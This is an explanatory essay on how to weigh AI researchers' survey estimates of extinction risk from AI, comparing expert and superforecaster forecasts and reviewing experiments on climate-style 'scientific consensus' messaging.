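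The claim about half of researchers is based on the question that got the highest answers, which asked about losing control of AI. In 2023, 51% of the people who answered it gave at least a 10% chance. Of the 2,637 people who answered one of the three questions about extinction-level outcomes, about 47% gave at least 10%, while 38% did on the general question. The claim was more defensible when Harris made it in early 2023, because 48% had given at least 10% on the general question the year before. The claim also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which the questions included alongside extinction, and treats the people who replied as if they were the whole field. A more careful version would be that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

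The words "at least" matter too. People like round numbers, so many of the 51% probably answered exactly 10%, which would make the share who gave more than 10% lower. "At least" and "more than" are easy to confuse. Grace and colleagues write "at least a 10% chance" in their abstract but "greater than 10%" in one sentence of the paper itself.

The word "consensus" appears in serious policy work as well as in slogans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) are a significant threat. It cites the 38% figure correctly and mentions that the question assumes very powerful AI. But 38% is a minority, and Grace and colleagues found a wide range of views on almost everything they asked about. Respondents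 agreed much more about what to do. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. A speaker who wants to report agreement could truthfully say that most AI researchers favour more work on safety.

That leaves the median, which was 5% for three of the four questions. Many listeners won't know what a median is, and the sentence has to say what the 5% is a chance of, but neither problem is hard to fix:

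In a large 2023 survey, a typical AI researcher gave about a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control of their future.

This version leaves out how much researchers disagree, and it may frighten people less than the claim about half of them. But a critic who looks up the survey will find that this version accurately reports what the respondents said, whether or not their estimates deserve any trust.

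Some news reports claim instead that most experts see no scientific support for an imminent danger. Neither of the two large surveys included a question about scientific support or imminent danger. The nearest evidence is that 55% of Grace's respondents attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But those concerns could include anything from lost jobs to killer robots, and the same respondents gave a median of 5% for an extinction-level outcome within 100 years. A researcher could easily believe that there is no scientific proof of danger, that nothing terrible will happen soon, and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years. Newspapers that report only the first two beliefs mislead readers about as much as campaigners who report only the third.

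## Whether AI researchers are authorities on extinction

A listener who can't check the technical arguments needs some other way to tell whether AI researchers know anything special about extinction. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a layperson can look at when specialists disagree:

- the arguments they give, and how well each side answers the other
- how many other experts agree with them
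- their credentials, and what other experts think of them
- interests or biases that might distort their views
- how often they have been right before

Goldman calls people experts if they hold many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard, nobody can yet show that they are an expert on extinction from AI, because nobody knows the right answer. He also allows a weaker sense, in which experts know the evidence and leading researchers' views on it, whether or not their own conclusions are right. Many AI researchers may not meet even this weaker standard, since most of the experts in Severin Field's survey had not heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous.

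### Building AI and predicting its effects

AI researchers know how to design, train and test AI systems, but the probability of extinction also depends on many things outside computing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in particular dangers and the rest *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting world events. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar sorts their arguments about AI into six disputes:

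| Dispute | Who would know |
|---|---|
| Whether advanced AI will arrive in time | AI researchers |
| Whether it will emerge suddenly | AI researchers |
| Whether its goals will differ from ours | AI researchers |
| Whether it will have a reason to kill people | AI researchers, in part |
| Whether it could kill everyone | Biologists, military planners, engineers |
| Whether people will put it in charge of critical systems | Students of politics and business |

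The right-hand column is a rough judgement, but it shows how much of the problem lies outside the researchers' field. Sceptics in the tournament argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that it might use engineered diseases or attack supply chains. Someone who designs neural networks has no special knowledge of either point.

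Climate scientists can forecast warming with much more authority than AI researchers can forecast extinction. Warming forecasts come from physics-based models that separate groups build and run, and that anyone with the data can compare with past temperatures. AI researchers have no shared model of how AI would affect a society, let alone destroy one, so each improvises an estimate. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at between 10% and 20% but told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" from "gut feeling". On another occasion he said more than 50%.

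The philosopher Moti Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that under uncertainty, experts' judgments are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts suffer from much the same biases. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, members of the educated public did about as badly as the bottom 3% of the tournament's participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, individual participants did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is a poor sign for forecasts of extinction, because extinction has no trend to extend.

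Credentials also do little to show whether AI researchers are authorities on extinction. Goldman treats them as a record of agreement within a field, since established members award them to people who have mastered its methods. Hinton and Yann LeCun share a Turing Award, which shows that both have mastered building neural networks but not which of them is right about extinction.

### How far the groups disagree

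A listener who wants to follow the experts has to choose a group first, and the groups give very different answers:

| Group | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Published AI researchers (Grace's survey) | 2023 | AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 5% |
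| People who attended a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. Permanent disempowerment is easier to imagine than the death of nearly everyone, and one person at the summit put extinction itself below 10%. But the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament answered the same question, and the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'.

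*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The tournament's original report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), describes their disagreement about AI as the largest of all. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

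These failed debates also make it hard for a layperson to judge experts by their arguments. Goldman points out that you can sometimes tell who knows more without understanding the subject. If one speaker answers every objection and the other has no reply, the first probably knows the subject better, though he warns that a quick, polished speaker may just be well rehearsed. In the tournament, both sides had replies, and neither had given way after millions of words of debate.

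Experts and superforecasters agree much more on less extreme questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts a separate panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters on this panel also tend to expect similar progress in AI, but for very different reasons, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A campaigner could therefore say with some confidence that both groups expect AI to cause a serious disaster by 2050, but a disaster of that size would be far less severe than extinction.

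The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' worry therefore depends largely on the speed of progress, which AI researchers do know something about.

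### Why safety specialists are more worried

The summit's 59 respondents included leaders and prominent thinkers from organisations that work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and nine said 70% or more. They have probably thought about extinction much longer than the typical AI researcher, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to take such jobs.

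A survey of AI safety specialists could mostly reflect who chose to enter the field. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 100 put the risk of extinction at 25% and 900 put it at 1%. Half of the worried students go into safety work, and so does one in 100 of the others, which makes 50 worried specialists and nine unworried ones. The median estimate is then 25% among the specialists and 1% among the students, even though nobody has learned anything on the job.

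The example shows only that we should expect a high median among specialists whether or not their work gives them good evidence of danger. It doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since the 100 students may have worried because they understood the arguments better. The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved their attention. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos to read before polling them. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably formed their opinions earlier.

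Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because someone who is convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, leaving ordinary AI research with people who are less worried. So neither the specialists nor the wider field is a neutral sample of people who have looked at the question.

### What company staff and academics stand to gain

Goldman considers bias one of the easier things for a layperson to check, and gives an example from medicine. A 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs found that 38% of the conclusions were unfavourable when non-profit organisations had paid for the research, compared with 5% when drug companies had.

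The pressures on AI researchers differ by workplace. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that takes over AI research and improves itself faster and faster. Twenty researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Staff at the leading companies said they discussed such scenarios regularly and that their bosses encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and many had hardly considered such scenarios.

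Company researchers and academics could each discount the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched AI improve at first hand and had seen repeated predictions of its limits fail. They also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. The suspicion that companies also exaggerate the danger, as marketing, is a separate one. Academics have a reason to stay quiet. One PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding.

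The interviews help explain the split but can't measure it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers also didn't ask for a probability of extinction.

Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect than one person's, because every colleague a layperson might consult shares it. He mentions research communities that overstate their findings to outsiders to win funding. Safety specialists could be accused of this too. Donors fund their work out of fear of AI, and a specialist who decided that the risk was negligible might need a new career. A layperson will have trouble finding an expert in any of these groups who has nothing to gain or lose.

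### How much agreement counts for

When hundreds of researchers give a probability of 5% or more, their answers may amount to far fewer than hundreds of pieces of evidence. Goldman shows why with the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction. She also thinks a certain researcher would have an 80% chance of being worried if it does, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Learning that he is worried doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, so her probability rises from 10% to 18%. If ten such researchers were all worried and had each reached that conclusion separately, the odds would double ten times, to 1,024:9, and she could be 99% sure. If the other nine had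 copied the first, her probability should stay at 18%.

Most people are neither copyists nor completely independent. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement is worth something if

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false).

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If she would agree 40% of the time either way, her agreement adds nothing. It does add something if she has read the first expert's argument and looked for mistakes, because she might have found one.

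Some AI researchers who agree about extinction risk probably reached their views independently, while others took them from the same sources or from colleagues. Field and his co-authors trace much of the worry about self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and later to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Participants in their study generally reported that colleagues thought as they did, which suggests that opinions spread within institutions. This makes the number of sceptics weaker evidence too, since an academic who dismisses the danger because everyone in the department does is no more independent than a company researcher who fears it for the same reason.

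The respondents to Grace's survey who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They can't all have been repeating arguments they had barely encountered, but it is hard to say where else their answer came from.

Combining many opinions improves accuracy when people make different mistakes. On the tournament questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But if most researchers overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason, the median will be wrong too, and surveying more of them won't correct it.

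### What their forecasting record shows

Goldman thinks a record of correct predictions may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because checking a prediction is often much easier than making it. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could have worked out whether it would happen, but anybody in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it does. People who watch astronomers get such predictions right repeatedly can trust them without learning astronomy.

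In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with the results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd, a writer who follows AI closely, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

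The tournament's results support the same conclusion. On four questions about AI, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

Some forecasts of AI progress were about right, and some were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast almost exactly right for two tests of AI's abilities and fairly close for two more, though 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skills. People who are very worried about AI have sometimes expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, in *Grading AI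 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

AI researchers have a better record on AI progress than superforecasters do, but this doesn't show that they are also right about extinction. The institute checked for a connection in the tournament and found that people who did well on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of existential risk than people who did badly.

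Experts may also have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters partly because they were enthusiastic about the technology. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts on climate technology expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected about half as much. The actual figure was 0.01 million. AI experts also expected more from their technology than superforecasters did, but their higher forecasts happened to be closer to the truth.

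Superforecasters who admit that they underestimated AI should probably raise their estimates of extinction, but not necessarily to the experts' level. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction on the assumption that *artificial general intelligence*, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070:

| | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 |
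|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

(The first column differs from the earlier figures because fewer people answered this survey.) Under the assumption, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples, but the experts' estimate is still six times as high as theirs, compared with about nine times without it. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and no test of AI's abilities has settled that.

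Extinction is also an especially bad subject for building a track record. If it happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 5% chance will have given survival 95%, and one who gave extinction 0.38% will have given survival 99.62%. The second figure for survival is only 1.05 times the first, so survival would be almost no evidence about who understood the danger. Karger and colleagues suspect that when there is little chance of an embarrassing correction, people look harder for evidence that confirms their beliefs. Participants who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

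### How far a listener should move

Researchers' opinions can still be worth something to a listener whose own estimate has even less behind it. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, mostly because it sounds like science fiction. He hears that the median researcher says 5%. If he gives that opinion a weight of *w*, his new estimate is

(1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 5%.

With equal weight for himself and the researchers (*w* = 0.5), he moves to 3%. The result depends on the weight, and even more on whose opinion he hears:

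| Whose median he hears | Weight of 10% | Weight of 50% | Weight of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (0.38%) | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.44% |
| AI experts in the tournament (3%) | 1.2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Published AI researchers (5%) | 1.4% | 3% | 4.6% |
| People at the summit (25%) | 3.4% | 13% | 22.6% |

At equal weight, an outsider could end up anywhere from 0.69% to 13%, and if he defers to the superforecasters, hearing from experts makes him less worried. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the two lower rows include permanent disempowerment, but that affects all three columns. The summit's median is the hardest of the four to justify as a guide for an outsider, because it depends so heavily on who goes into safety work. Superforecasters are the least affected by this selection, but they have the worst record on AI. Someone who takes both facts seriously might reasonably settle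 between the superforecasters and the published researchers, at somewhere from 0.4% to 5%.

The averaging method also matters. Some forecasters prefer to average two odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 1:99 and 1:19 then give a probability of about 2.3% instead of 3%. For the summit's median, the difference is much larger, 5.5% instead of 13%, because this method gives less influence to a single high number.

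All of this assumes that the man formed his 1% estimate before hearing from any experts. If he had already read that many AI researchers were worried, and took that into account when he chose 1%, hearing it again should hardly change his estimate.

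## Whether telling people about expert agreement changes their minds

People may give researchers' opinions much more or much less weight than they should. Psychologists have measured responses to messages about expert agreement for more than a decade, mostly by telling people that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. The message reliably corrects people's ideas of what scientists think, but it has much less effect on their own beliefs, and less still on their support for action.

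### The gateway belief model

*Perceived consensus* is the share of experts a person believes agree, whether or not the belief is right. According to the *gateway belief model*, correcting it changes people's own beliefs and worries, which in turn change their support for action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, describe a chain with three links:

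1. A woman who thinks that two thirds of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change hears that 97% do, and raises her estimate.
2. She takes agreement among experts as a sign that they are right, so she becomes surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and she worries more.
3. Because she believes and worries more, she thinks society should do more about it.

The effect should shrink at each link. The message states the share of scientists who agree, so people who trust it can correct their estimate at once. Their belief in climate change also depends on their politics, their friends and what they have read before. Their support for action depends on all of that and on what the action would cost. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) points out that the message doesn't mention any solutions.

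The 2015 experiment shows how quickly the effect fades. Of 1,104 Americans, 989 saw one of ten versions of the message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and 115 read unrelated material. Everyone answered the same questions before and afterwards, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. Van der Linden and colleagues then calculated how strongly a change in one answer went with a change in the next. Each extra point of perceived consensus, for example, went with 0.12 points of extra belief that climate change is happening. Multiplying along all the links gives the total effects that the model implies:

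| Answer | Implied effect of the message (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Share of scientists who agree | +12.8 |
| Climate change is happening | +1.5 |
| Humans cause it | +1.9 |
| Worry | +1.3 |
| Support for action | +0.5 |

The figure for support adds the contributions of the two beliefs and of worry:

0.08 × 1.54 + 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.19 × 1.25 ≈ 0.5.

Correcting people's estimates by almost 13 points raises support by half a point. Support averaged 75 out of 100 before anyone saw the message, so it had limited room to grow.

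### Larger experiments

The 2019 paper describes a repeat of the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. To hide the purpose, the survey also included questions about the Apple Watch and drunk driving, and participants believed they were seeing a statement picked at random from a large collection. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, give the average changes:

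| Answer | Saw the message | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scientists who agree (0 to 100) | +16.8 | +0.6 |
| Global warming is happening (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Humans cause it (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Support for action (1 to 7) | +0.11 | +0.03 |

All five differences between the groups are statistically significant, but those in the lower rows are small. Support rose by 0.08 points more in the message group, as if one person in 12 had moved up one point and nobody else had moved.

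Psychologists often use *Cohen's d* to compare experiments that use different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If *d* is 0.47, a randomly chosen person who saw the message has roughly a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If *d* is 0.02, the chance is 50.6%, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

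Those two values come from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which had 10,527 participants on six continents. A third saw the 97% message, a third saw a longer message, and a third were a control group. The 97% message raised perceived consensus, with a *d* of 0.47. For support for public action, *d* was only 0.02, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect. The researchers recruited through social media, and two thirds of the participants had a university degree. Before seeing a message, participants already put scientific agreement at 85% on average, which left less room to raise their estimates than there would be in most populations.

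*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. It looked only at how much people thought scientists agreed and whether people believed the fact the message was about.

| Outcome | United States (6,301 people) | 27 countries | 43 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
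| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 (all beliefs) |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 | – |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | – |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 | – |

The American figures look larger partly because van der Linden and colleagues divided by the variation in how much people changed, which is smaller than the variation in what they believe. Dividing the gain in belief that warming is happening by the variation in that belief gives about 0.07, close to the result from the 27 countries. The combined figures may also be somewhat high. For some of the experiments, researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Those experiments averaged 0.36 for perceived consensus and 0.08 for belief, but there were so few of them that the true effect on belief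 could be zero.

The longer message in the 27-country test added that 88% of surveyed experts who wrote the United Nations' climate reports consider climate change a crisis. This addition made no difference to participants' worry, support for action or even belief that there is a crisis. One explanation is that participants already thought 84% of experts would call it a crisis. Bojana Većkalov, who co-led the research, told Cosmos that this small gap "might have prevented any further changes in beliefs". Another is that 88% wasn't convincing enough, because it implies that one expert in eight disagrees.

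People usually encounter claims about expert agreement in the news, alongside other information. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a statement of the scientific consensus on climate change inside a news article and tested it on 1,048 people. The article raised people's estimates of expert agreement about as much as the statement alone did, but neither changed their other attitudes to climate change. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports more success with brief conversations on Americans' doorsteps, though only 158 people took part, and talking about the climate with a visitor is very different from reading a headline.

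The effect may also wear off. In an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov, Americans who saw a consensus message became surer that humans are changing the climate, but six months later their beliefs no longer differed significantly from what they had been before. They never became more supportive of climate policies. A campaign would repeat its message, which might make the effect last, but people who have already corrected their estimate of expert agreement would learn little from hearing the number again.

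### Whether perceived consensus is the cause

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, reanalysed the data from the 2015 experiment. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he objects that the published averages for belief, worry and support combined people who had seen the message with people who hadn't. When he compared the two groups' final answers, the group that saw the message scored 1.3 points higher on belief in climate change and 2.5 points higher on both worry and support. None of these differences was statistically significant.

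Kahan also objects to the way the model links the answers. The researchers randomly assigned only the message, so they could show that it raised perceived consensus, but the links from perceived consensus to belief and then to support are only correlations. If some participants grow more agreeable as the survey goes on and raise all their answers the second time, their perceived consensus, belief and support will rise together whether or not one causes another.

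Van der Linden and colleagues reply that a message can work through an intermediate step even if its overall effect is too small to detect, especially with a control group of 115 people. They also say Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, since this removes differences that existed before the experiment. By that measure, the message significantly increased worry and the belief that humans are responsible. Their larger experiment found significant effects on every answer.

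The larger experiment is good evidence that the message has an effect, but it doesn't establish that the message works by raising people's estimates of expert agreement. Hearing that 97% of scientists agree could strengthen someone's belief directly, while her new estimate merely shows that she read the message. This matters for AI because, if perceived consensus is what changes beliefs, campaigners could find out in advance where a message might work by asking people what they think experts believe. Otherwise, knowing that there is a large gap between the public's guess and the truth would be much less useful to them.

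Participants may also just repeat the number they saw. In the 2015 experiment, nearly a third of those who saw the message answered exactly 97% afterwards. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that the message corrects misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97% is assumed to come from memory or a wish to please the researchers. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave other numbers. This suggests they weren't just repeating the number, though the most attentive readers might both remember it and find the message more persuasive.

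The measure of support is weak too. Participants in 2015 said whether "people" should be doing more or less to reduce climate change. Someone can answer "much more" and still oppose every law that would cost her money. Answers changed little even on this question, so the experiments give no reason to expect a consensus message alone to win many votes for a costly policy.

### Group identity

Kahan's broader theory is that such messages might fail because people tend to accept evidence that fits their group's values and to distrust experts who contradict those values. On this view, a conservative who hears that 97% of scientists agree may conclude that scientists are biased, which would drive political groups further apart.

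A few experiments support this prediction. John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a consensus message backfired among Americans with strong free-market beliefs, and Toby Bolsen and James Druckman found a similar reaction among politically knowledgeable Republicans. But when Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tried again with a larger American sample, the message reduced the influence of free-market beliefs.

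Most of the later evidence goes against Kahan. Republicans in the 2015 experiment responded more strongly than Democrats, and right-leaning participants in the 27 countries corrected their estimates slightly more than others. This was probably because they started with lower estimates and so had more to correct. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. It found no evidence that consensus messages backfire overall, although they may irritate conservatives, who can feel that someone is telling them what to think.

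*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which describes a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, argues that people use a message about scientific consensus to judge climate scientists' character as well as the climate. This could matter more for AI, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may be building the technology, whereas a climate scientist who warns about warming isn't causing it. Listeners could take the AI researcher's warning as unusually honest, or they could doubt that someone still doing the work believes it.

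### When experts visibly disagree

A consensus message usually has to compete with experts who reject the consensus. The political strategist Frank Luntz understood this in 2002, when he advised opponents of climate policy to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate".

In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, showed participants how many members of an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing claims on which nearly all the experts agreed from claims that divided them. The opposing comments seem to have made more of an impression on them than the exact counts.

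An experiment by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that a small amount of scientific disagreement weakened support for environmental policy. A meta-analysis of research on uncertainty in science communication found that, on average, revealing disagreement among experts made attitudes only slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12) and did not make the message less credible. So a speaker who admits that experts disagree will probably be a little less persuasive, but listeners won't necessarily trust her less.

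False claims about dissent have less predictable effects than true claims about consensus. In *The Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, van der Linden studied what happens when misinformation lowers perceived consensus. He told PsyPost that it was harder to predict which beliefs or emotions would change, though support for action fell in the end.

Van der Linden and colleagues recommend warning people in advance that interest groups will try to exaggerate scientific disagreement, and they cite experiments in which this protected the effect of the consensus message. Such a warning is appropriate for fabricated petitions, but it would mislead people about AI, where the disagreement is real. Yann LeCun rejects the danger, and superforecasters put the risk far below most AI researchers' estimates. For the same reason, a journalist who quotes one worried researcher and one sceptic represents opinion more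 fairly on AI than on whether humans are warming the planet.

An experiment on nuclear power tested a message that showed considerable disagreement among scientists. About 1,600 Americans each saw the share of scientists, of their own political party or of the opposing party who support expanding nuclear energy. People who saw that 65% of scientists support it raised their estimates of scientists' support by about nine points more than people who saw a party's figure. More conservative participants raised their estimates less, unlike in most of the climate research.

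The effect on attitudes is much less clear. One analysis linked larger increases in perceived consensus to more favourable views of nuclear power, while another linked them to less favourable views and less trust in scientists. The researchers interpret the second result as a possible backfire, perhaps because people feel bad when they discover how little they knew. A simpler possibility is that the people who raised their estimates most had probably started with the lowest ones, and may have disliked nuclear power all along. The researchers showed every group a message and measured attitudes only afterwards, so they couldn't rule this out. Their results are good evidence that a 65% message changes perceived consensus, but not that it changes attitudes.

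### Consensus messages about beneficial AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) also tests the gateway belief model directly on AI. In two preregistered experiments, researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech University and Stony Brook University examined whether messages about scientific consensus increase support for "socially good" AI. They did not test whether such messages make people fear extinction or support slowing AI down.

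The messages indirectly affected support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. People who saw a message perceived more agreement among scientists. Perceiving more agreement was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with greater support. Hope played the role that worry plays in the climate model.

The strength of each path depended on *collective scientific efficacy*, meaning how well people think scientists can work together. The effect ran more strongly through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could, and more strongly through hope among those with more confidence. This makes sense, because people have little reason to be hopeful about a project if they think those running it can't cooperate.

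These results are some evidence that people look to scientists for guidance on AI as they do on the climate. But they are open to Kahan's objection, because an indirect effect relies on correlations between the later answers and doesn't show that people who saw the message ended up more supportive than people who didn't. The results also concern good news, which people can respond to by supporting more research, whereas people frightened by bad news may want to restrict AI, deny the danger or stop thinking about it. If anything, the experiments suggest that the AI industry could use consensus messages as well as its critics can, since researchers also agree about many of AI's benefits.

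### How much carries over to extinction risk

The climate message reports near-unanimity about a fact, while messages about extinction report widely scattered estimates of a future event. A listener who defers completely to experts will become almost certain that humans are changing the climate when she hears that 97% of climate scientists agree. If she hears that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome, she will believe the chance is 5%, which will reassure her if she had thought it was 20%.

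Few of the climate experiments tested a message like "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction". Among messages that gave a percentage, Van Stekelenburg and colleagues included only those reporting at least 82% agreement. Surveys of AI researchers have not found nearly that much agreement on any but the weakest claims about extinction. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues also included messages saying only that a large number of experts agree, for example that 300 scientists had produced a report. The one-sentence statement of 2023, which gives no percentage, is more like those.

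Correcting perceived consensus can increase worry only if people underestimate how worried experts are. Many people apparently did in early September 2026, judging by their surprise that researchers debate the odds of extinction. After so much publicity, some may now overestimate how worried experts are. For example, someone might believe that 70% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The accurate figure from 2023 is between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so an accurate message would lower that person's estimate, and the gateway belief model predicts that they would worry less.

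An exaggerated message would worry him more, since under the model a false number works as well as a true one if people believe it. The climate campaigners had an advantage because the accurate number was also the most persuasive.

There are also reasons to expect a larger effect for AI than for climate change. Most adults had settled views about the climate before these experiments began, and many already supported action. Fewer people have thought about how AI could cause extinction, so they may be readier to rely on experts. In the 27 countries, the message improved estimates of expert agreement most among people who hadn't heard it before. But Americans say they trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists.

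Campaigners might do better by reporting what researchers want done, because the effect shrinks at each link and a message about policy would have fewer links between it and support for action. They could cite the 70% of surveyed researchers who wanted more priority for AI safety research. But that figure is much closer to the nuclear message's 65% than to the climate message's 97%. The nuclear experiment also couldn't show that people who learned what scientists supported came to support it themselves.

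## What experiments with AI extinction messages found

Researchers and campaigners have been testing warnings about extinction from AI on the public since 2022. To learn whether experts' opinions persuade people, they have to separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what the speaker explains, which is difficult because most warnings combine the two. A viewer who starts to worry after watching a famous physicist describe how AI could escape control may have responded to the physicist, the description or both. No test so far has cleanly separated these effects, though some come closer than others.

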